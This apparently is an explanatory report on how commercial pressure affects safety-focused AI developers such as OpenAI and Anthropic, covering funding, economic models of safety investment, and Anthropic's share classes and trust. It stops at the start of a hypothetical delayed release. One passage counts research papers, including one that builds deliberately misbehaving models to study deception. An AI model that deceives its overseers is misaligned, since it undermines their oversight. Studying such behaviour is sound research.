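# Commercial Pressure on Safety-Focused AI Developers, and What Their Enterprise Products Prove

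## Why safety-focused AI developers sell to companies

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began with the stated aim of making such systems safe. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Dario Amodei and six other OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei left partly because OpenAI seemed to be paying too little attention to safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both companies now sell their models. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its commercial position largely to an early focus on business customers.

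A safety-focused developer is a company that builds AI models and was founded partly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Its best models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable in existence at a given time. Its enterprise products are models, or software built around them, that it sells to organisations rather than individual consumers.

It is odd for people to build and sell a technology they think may be disastrous, and Anthropic's staff admit this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position peculiar and defend it as a bet: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. That argument explains why these developers build AI, but they have given further reasons for selling it, the oldest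 of which is that sales bring in money.

### Paying for computing power

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, which OpenAI first tried to pay for with donations. It later said it had raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts from cloud companies (OpenAI, 2024). In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, its term for a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The cash donations came to less than 1.5% of that estimate. In October 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019).

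OpenAI first tried to raise money from investors without selling anything. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI ruled out commercial products for the time being and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe general intelligence.

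That plan lasted fifteen months, until OpenAI released an API (application programming interface) in June 2020. The API let a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's machines and get text back. Early users included Reddit and the study-tool company Quizlet. OpenAI (2020) wrote that selling products was one way to fund its mission. It also gave a safety reason, which was that deploying powerful AI well would be hard and the company would learn how by watching real customers use a weaker system. An API also let OpenAI review each application before launch and cut off abusers, which it could not do after publishing a model for anyone to download. This is a sound argument for selling access rather than giving the model away, but a weaker one for selling access rather than not releasing the model at all.

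In 2024, OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show its technology could generate revenue in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product. Its 2020 account presented customers' payments as a way to help cover costs, whereas the 2024 account treats them mainly as a signal to investors, who cover the costs. OpenAI had an interest in the later account, since it was then arguing for a more conventional corporate structure that investors would prefer. But that account fits the sums involved, and it implies that the enterprise product served almost from the start as proof that the technology could generate revenue.

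### Access to frontier models, and influence

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest early statement of its reasoning, argues mainly that safety research needs frontier models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to someone else's model is not enough, because research on a model's internal workings and training requires developing the system in-house.

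The essay concedes that safety-motivated research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It proposes balancing these risks but gives no rule for doing so.

These arguments support having a frontier model, but a developer can have one without selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research before putting it on the market. The argument for selling depends on the cost of compute, and *Core views* hardly discusses it. Askell and Carlsmith make that argument explicitly, writing that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

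In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, roughly because it doesn't discuss what founders, funders and employees stand to gain from going faster, or why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The idea of a "race to the top" has since provided an answer of sorts to the second complaint.

### What "race to the top" means

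People usually fear that competition in AI will lead developers to cut corners on safety to get ahead. In 2019 OpenAI said it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid such a race. Anthropic hopes competition can instead encourage developers to improve safety. *Core views* contains the related idea that other developers may invest in safety research for their own benefit if it visibly makes models more valuable.

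In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for assessing the dangers of its models and deciding whether to develop or release them. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and set safety requirements for each level. If the models advanced faster than Anthropic's ability to meet these requirements, the company had to pause training more powerful ones. To keep growing, it therefore had to solve the safety problem. Anthropic hoped that if every leading developer adopted such rules, commercial rivalry would push all of them to finish the safety work sooner.

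*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), delivered two months later at the government summit in Britain, extended the term to countries. In this version, companies and governments would borrow from one another's safety frameworks, and governments would turn the best parts into testing regimes with real oversight. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports a more commercial version, in which Anthropic sets off the race by the way it competes in the market.

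These versions depend on different conditions. The one built on rules requires rivals to bind themselves too, since a developer that pauses alone merely loses time. The one built on government adoption requires legislators to act. The one built on sales requires rivals to believe that safety is part of what customers are buying. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks resembling Anthropic's, but that shared regulatory pressure could have produced the resemblance without any race. Dubach also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic now that it competes seriously with them for revenue. That seems doubtful, because companies readily copy whatever is taking business from them. But they copy what they think won the business, which may be coding ability rather than safety.

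### Why companies became the main customers

Safety-focused AI developers sell to companies partly because a business can spend far more than an individual. A developer needs more than 400 subscribers paying $20 a month to match one business that spends $100,000 a year. Anthropic reported on the website for its share offering that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

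Business spending also grows with the work done. Developers commonly charge companies by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a customer that moves from drafting emails to running automated agents all day pays far more, even if it signs up no new employees. Customers can lose control of this spending. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous, but bills that large are a risk for the developer because they lead customers to look for cheaper models.

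Business buyers also ask for reliability and security. Dubach lists Pfizer, United Airlines and Novo Nordisk among Anthropic's customers, and describes contracts in regulated industries that were decided by side-by-side trials. A drug company has to care whether a model invents a test result or leaks a patient's file, partly because of the legal risk. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes buyers turning towards reliability, security and measurable value. This demand is the best opportunity for a safety-focused developer, because its researchers have spent years getting models to behave as intended. However, in Futurum's survey of 820 decision-makers, the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%).

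### Three claims that a product may be offered to prove

When a developer points to its enterprise sales, it may be offering them as evidence for any of three claims:

- **The product claim:** the product works, in that customers get useful results from it.
- **The business claim:** the developer can cover its costs from what customers pay.
- **The safety claim:** safety is compatible with winning customers or, in a stronger form, helps to win them.

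Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for a model that reads claim files, and saves $3 million in staff time. The product claim holds, but the developer spends $1.3 million on the computing power this customer uses, so the contract loses money and counts against the business claim. If the insurer chose the model because it was the fastest in a trial, and never asked about the developer's safety policy, the sale shows that a developer with a safety policy can win a customer, but not that the policy helped. To show that, one would need to know that the same product would have sold worse without the policy.

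A sale tests even the weaker form of the safety claim only if the safety policy made the product more expensive, slower, more likely to refuse requests or more limited in features. When Anthropic introduced its scaling policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or disrupt its availability. If that was true, sales made on those terms are very weak evidence of whether customers will put up with safety measures that inconvenience them.

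A product can be useful to customers without being profitable for its developer. According to Dubach, the insurer AIG reported that Claude made its underwriting work eight to ten times faster in an 18-month pilot. That is evidence about the product, but it doesn't show how much it cost Anthropic to serve the pilot. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavier use doesn't necessarily bring AI companies closer to profit, because each prompt costs so much to answer.

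Four business terms help distinguish the claims. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers; on the imaginary insurer's contract it is minus 30%. Net revenue retention is existing customers' current spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier. If the insurer raises its spending from $1 million to $1.5 million, its retention figure is 150%, but at the same margin the developer loses more than before. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 gives a run-rate of $68 billion, which is a projection, not a year's sales. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, whether or not sales keep pace.

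### Everyday reliability and catastrophic risk

Another problem with the safety claim is that "safety" covers two different things, everyday reliability and catastrophic risk. Everyday reliability is freedom from errors that harm the customer using the product, such as false statements, data leaks or unwanted actions. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, mostly to people who neither bought nor sold the product. The first version of the scaling policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave as examples "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

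Customers have good reason to pay for reliability but little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe, because most of the damage would fall on others. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by one in ten thousand prevents $20 million of expected damage a year. An insurer that would bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage gains only $200 a year from that safeguard, and would not accept a noticeably slower model in return. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic compared its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a launch, which "ultimately benefits customers". The comparison overstates the benefit to customers, because people who buy cars ride in them, whereas the victims of an engineered pathogen would mostly be people who had never used the model that helped to make it.

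Research priorities show a similar split. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also examined how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and also makes chatbots more helpful. Only one paper built deliberately misbehaving models to study deception, two were about systems that are safe by design, and none covered dangers from several AI systems interacting. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect companies' incentives to work on these three areas to grow much. The count leaves out unpublished work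 and is now more than two years old, but the reasoning about incentives does not depend on it.

The two kinds of safety overlap, since a developer that cannot keep a model from inventing policy clauses is unlikely to control a far more capable one. But preventing such errors is weaker evidence that the developer could control the more capable model. In *Core views*, Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a spotless record in insurance offices would be expected in either case.

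### The worry about depending on revenue

The fear that counts against the founding arguments is that a developer which sells products to support its safety work will end up cutting that work to make sales. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. Once the developer has taken on investors and computing bills sized for rapid growth, a delay that would once have set some researchers back a few months means lost sales, and perhaps the loss of the company. Anyone proposing a safety measure then has to justify it to people with strong reasons to find it unnecessary. Delaney and colleagues left companies' stated values out of their analysis partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

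"The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Anthropic's chief, Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with "less commercial pressure". Concern about this pressure grew with Anthropic's flotation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. At the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic had been obsessed with safety from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic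 is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

Revenue can also make a developer more independent. A developer with thousands of paying customers can more easily refuse one of them, and it needs less from any single investor. So one would expect sales to grow fast whether the founders or the critics were right. The two sides disagree about what the developer does when a safety measure would mean losing a large customer or a few months' lead.

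## Economic models: when do customers pay for safety?

Whether a safety measure wins or loses customers depends largely on who suffers when an AI model goes wrong and on what the measure does to the product. Economists and computer scientists have written several small mathematical models of this problem. These can't establish how real buyers behave, but they show what would have to be true for a market to reward safety. Their conclusions differ a good deal, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

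### One provider and several competing clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes closest to describing enterprise sales. One provider sells access to its model to several firms that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves money, but it may also give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then suffers the bad publicity or pays the fine. Events happen in this order:

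1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much further safety work to do for its own use of the model.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Before the access fee, it costs a client this much to produce one unit of whatever it sells:

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β

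Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, b is the extra cost of avoidable accidents at the outset, n_eff is the effective amount of safety data behind the model, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5. One unit of safety data gives a cost of 0.5, four units give 0.4, and sixteen give 0.35. Each quadrupling of the data removes half of the remaining avoidable cost, so further safety work is soon no longer worth the money.

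The client and the provider both contribute data to n_eff. The client's own data count in full because they fit its business. The provider's data are more general, so they count for less. Tsoy raises their amount to a power ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, 100 examples from the provider count as much as 10 of the client's own. But the provider's work benefits every client at once.

### A worked example with two clients

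In the last step, prices fall as the firms sell more. With two clients, firm 1 sells

q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

and earns q₁² per unit of market size. The costs c₁ and c₂ now include access fees. The substitutability γ measures how readily customers swap one firm's product for the other's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the products are identical). Tsoy scales money so that nobody would pay more than 1 for a unit.

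Let γ = 0.5 and let both firms have a unit cost of 0.5. Each sells 0.2 units at a price of 0.7 and earns 0.040. Now suppose that safety work would cut a firm's unit cost to 0.4. The table shows one firm's earnings before it pays for the work.

| | Rival does no safety work | Rival does safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does no safety work | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Firm does safety work | 0.064 | 0.058 |

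A firm that does the work alone gains 0.024. But its rival loses 0.005, so the two together gain only 0.019.

Suppose the work costs each firm 0.020. A firm earns more by doing it whether its rival does nothing (0.064 − 0.020 = 0.044, against 0.040) or does the same (0.058 − 0.020 = 0.038, against 0.035). Both firms therefore do it, which makes the product safer but leaves each with 0.038, less than the 0.040 it started with. This is why Tsoy finds that competing clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

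The firms' own customers gain because the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64. When customers' benefits are counted along with profits, two clients never invest too much, and at γ = 0.5 clients do so only when there are at least eight competitors. Tsoy's general results rely on an approximation that holds when the AI model changes costs only slightly, but the earnings in the table come from the exact formula.

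All of this depends on the client bearing the losses from its accidents. If travellers never discovered that the legal advice was wrong, or blamed somebody else, b would be close to zero and the agencies would have no reason to do safety work.

### What the provider gets back

In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It profits from safety only because clients will pay more for access to a safer model. However, the provider has already paid for the safety work by the time they bargain, so clients don't have to cover that cost. Each client and the provider split the gain from their deal according to bargaining strength.

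Suppose a safety project would save each of ten clients $1 million, and the provider can capture half of any gain. The provider expects to recover $5 million, so it turns down a $6 million project that would save its clients $10 million. The clients would be better off pooling their money to pay for the project, but each bargains alone.

The shortfall can be large. Under a flat subscription, as long as clients still do some safety work of their own, the provider's investment is proportional to φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is its bargaining power. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, it invests a quarter of what would maximise everyone's joint profit. Charging by the amount of text, as AI developers commonly do, reduces the investment further, by about 12% in the two-client example, because clients respond to the higher unit cost by producing less.

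If a provider does too little safety work, the final product may still be as safe. In Tsoy's model, clients top up the provider's work to the level they want, so across a wide range of cases the main effect is waste, because several firms each pay for work the provider could have done once. Safety falls when the provider's shared work would have gone further than any client would go alone. It would presumably also fall when clients can't do the work themselves, for example when it requires access to the internal workings of a model they only rent.

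### Rival providers and liability

The single provider is an obvious weakness, and Tsoy discusses in an appendix how to add others. A client can then threaten to switch, which lowers its fee. Safety investment stays the same, because the threat changes how the two sides divide the gain, not how much an extra dollar of safety work adds to it. Switching must cost something, or providers would undercut one another until none made any money. A potential new entrant also lowers fees. In one version, the existing provider makes a profit only if it can spread the cost of its safety work across enough clients. Under a subscription, that means more than two clients when φ is 0.5. Models that anyone can download also lower fees, although clients who actually used one would generally get a model with less safety work behind it.

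In its simplest form, this extension can't show whether safety wins business from rivals, which is what a safety-focused developer most wants to know. It pairs clients with providers at random before anyone invests in safety, so no client picks a provider because its AI model is safer. The extension shows only that a client will pay more for a safer version of the model it already uses.

Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't always increase its investment in safety. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and investment doesn't change. New liability encourages safety work by making avoidable accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The overall effect is to increase safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents.

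Two further limits matter more here. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and covers only frequent, smaller errors that decline smoothly as safety data grow. He also assumes that extra safety data never make the model less useful, since *a* already reflects the best balance between safety and usefulness. His analysis leaves out what a developer sacrifices when it delays a release or refuses a class of requests.

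### Rules that bind only the clients

Many enterprise customers, such as banks and hospitals, already have to meet safety rules of their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such rules might let a provider do less to make its AI safe. In the paper's model, a "generalist" builds an AI system, a "specialist" adapts it, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. Each one's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

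Suppose the generalist and the specialist share revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the generalist adds nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard regardless. The specialist adds all 0.49 and barely breaks even, while the generalist's profit rises to about 0.25. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

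Stronger rules on both the generalist and the specialist work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each makes 0.25. They couldn't get this result just by promising it, because the specialist moves last and would do better by cutting its share of the work. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

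Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which has simpler costs and no direct competition or bargaining. The effect therefore seems sensitive to modeling assumptions. Their model also can't show whether customers pay for safety, because it assumes that revenue rises with every unit of safety, regardless of whom the safety protects.

### When safety is a handicap

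Other models start from the opposite assumption, that safety takes away from what buyers want. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an established company and a newcomer. Each trains a model partly on the most useful answers and partly on the safest ones. These conflict, so training for safety reduces performance, and users choose the model that performs better. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

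Under these conditions the newcomer can win with a limited amount of data, even against a company with unlimited data. In a middle range, if an established company multiplies its data by 16, the newcomer has to multiply its own by only about 8, based on a growth rate estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, adding to the established company's data hardly increases the amount the newcomer needs. Jagadeesan and colleagues welcome the extra competition but warn of a race to the bottom on safety. A safety-focused developer that adopts a stricter standard than its rivals chooses to put itself in the established company's position. Its handicap disappears only if the safest answer is always also the most useful one, and only tests can show how far apart the two are in practice.

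*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with no customers involved. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

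In the simplest case nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(e × n)

with s stopping at 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions.

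In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when two teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish test scores for their new models, so they are probably closer to this case than to one where capabilities are hidden. Other race models suggest the opposite. In the two-firm model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

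Armstrong and colleagues get their result by assuming that the winner takes the prize and that safety only slows a team down. If safety also attracted paying customers, and their money helped improve capability, being careful might speed a team up. Anthropic hopes for roughly this from its "race to the top".

### Harm to people outside the sale

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield combine the two views. All three were then at OpenAI, and Askell later helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They accept the standard economic argument that buyers pay less for dangerous products and that companies selling them lose their reputation or end up in court. But they argue that a race can still lead companies to spend less on safety than they would like.

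They model this as a game in which each of two companies either develops responsibly or cuts corners. Suppose a company gets 3 if both are responsible, 1 if both cut corners, 4 if it alone cuts corners and 0 if it alone is responsible. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever it expects its rival to do. If customers punish a company that cuts corners alone, so that it gets 2 instead of 4, being responsible becomes the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be responsible too. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how customers could make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

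The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may not exist in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

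Customers can penalize a company only for safety failures that they can see and that hurt them. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A driver has a reason to pay for good brakes, but those brakes also protect pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Economists call harm to such people a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and adds that companies have even less incentive to prevent harm that is delayed, spread thinly or difficult to trace.

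One of Tsoy's appendices allows a rough calculation of the gap. Suppose avoidable accidents do ten times as much harm to people whom nobody compensates as they do to the client firms. The clients do no extra safety work as a result, because they bear none of that harm. But in the two-client example, with β = 1, the amount of safety work that would be best for everyone is about 3.3 times what the clients choose. This assumes that training can prevent all of the outside harm. If some of it is unavoidable, safer models also add to it, because they make production cheaper and firms therefore use them more. Tsoy applies the calculation to consumers, but it works the same way for anyone else who is harmed. It can't quantify the harm from catastrophes, which needn't follow the smooth curve in his cost formula.

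Liability is also less effective against catastrophes, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $500 billion therefore has reason to treat a $5 trillion disaster as a tenth of its real size, even if the courts would hold it fully responsible. Askell and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but it seems to deserve more attention, because even a perfect liability law would leave developers spending too little on the worst risks.

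A catastrophe would hurt customers too, but each has little reason to pay to prevent one, because a single purchase hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe and customers who pay nothing get the same protection. Developers who would be among the victims have a somewhat different problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the usual externality, where outsiders suffer all the harm, from a race in which disaster strikes all the racers alike. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are in the second situation, and they still cut their precautions.

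### What a safety-focused seller should expect

A business should pay more for a model that makes fewer errors, if those errors cost it money and it can detect the difference. The extra it pays should be at most what the errors would have cost it, and the developer will capture only part of that. Competition among customers strengthens the incentive to pay, because a firm with a more reliable model takes sales from its rivals. So the commercial version of the race to the top is plausible for everyday reliability.

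If two models are equally reliable, customers should pay almost no more for the one with precautions against catastrophe, because those precautions are worth so little to any one customer (only $200 a year to the insurer in the earlier example). If the precautions also make the model slower or more restrictive, its developer should lose sales. The developer would have to pay for the precautions out of profits from something else, or persuade governments to impose them on everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

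Work on catastrophic risk could still help sales. A buyer who can't judge a model's reliability may take strict precautions against catastrophe as a sign of careful engineering. Delaney and colleagues also thought a reputation for safe development would probably attract customers and talented staff. In both cases the buyer is paying for something it wants for itself, and would lose interest if a rival offered better proof of reliability or a stronger reputation.

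Published research fits the prediction about reliability less well than expected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, a category that includes medical and financial uses, invented facts and coding errors. Many of these problems harm paying customers directly, so companies ought to be working hard on them. They may be doing so in private, since a method that makes a product more reliable is worth keeping from competitors, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. But customers may also be unable to tell yet which AI model is more reliable. In that case, even reliability, the part of safety they have every reason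 to pay for, would earn developers less than the economic models predict.

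## Governing documents: what investors can demand and who can refuse them

If customers won't pay for precautions against catastrophe, a developer that takes them will sometimes have to give up revenue, and somebody needs the power to make it do that. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes who holds that power. Anthropic filed it on October 26 with its proposed charter, its trust agreement, and many of its supplier contracts. Under these documents, shareholders have almost no way to force the release of a model that Anthropic's leaders want to hold back, but there are fewer safeguards against the leaders releasing one too early.

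### A duty to balance

The public purpose in Anthropic's charter is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people it affects, but none of the three has set priority. The board could plausibly defend either postponing a model for a year or releasing it tomorrow as a fair balance.

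Courts would rarely second-guess how directors balance competing interests. Under Delaware's corporation statute, directors satisfy their duty to balance them if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. People who own no shares can't sue under these provisions, so most potential victims of a catastrophe have no way to enforce a duty that covers their interests.

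The duty is more useful to directors who want to turn money down. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Anthropic's directors may likewise delay a profitable model, but the duty does not clearly oblige them to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly".

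### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to a share of its profits from the right to vote, using five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
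| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote covers most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If every holder of Class A shares backed a resolution and the founders opposed it, the resolution would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that Class A holders will usually have no influence on the result of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to help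 insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

The founders' control far exceeds their financial stake. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and the seven together own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Their single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many shares they donate or Anthropic issues. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

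The founders could lose this control in two ways. First, if no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also go to it, and it passes. Second, the share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

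Investors often accept such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may therefore have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected the founders to make them rich, without much thought about whether the founders might one day use their votes to protect a costly delay.

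### What the trust controls

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company but a growing say over its board. The trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors. One of those seats has additional approval requirements, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the offering. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, so its appointees were level with the three other directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines, the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors until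 the trust filled its fourth seat, even though it had the right to appoint a majority.

Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal story, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but its power is narrower than that description suggests. The earlier charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The purpose, loops suggests, was presumably to give the trust time to object through its directors.

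Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. At the time of the filing, one of the five seats was vacant. The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks chosen for good governance rather than AI safety. The criticism seems fair, since none of the four comes from AI safety research. But they have less to lose than the staff if Anthropic's sales fall, and they can take advice on technical questions.

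The trustees' independence from the founders is harder to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, who directs the University of Texas law school's program on AI, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new appointments. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so the notice gives her a chance to lobby against a trustee she doesn't want, though not a veto. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

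### One delayed release

Suppose Anthropic has promised customers a new model for April. In March its testers ask for three more months because they have found that the model gives real help to people attacking power grids. The delay would cost $5 billion in sales.

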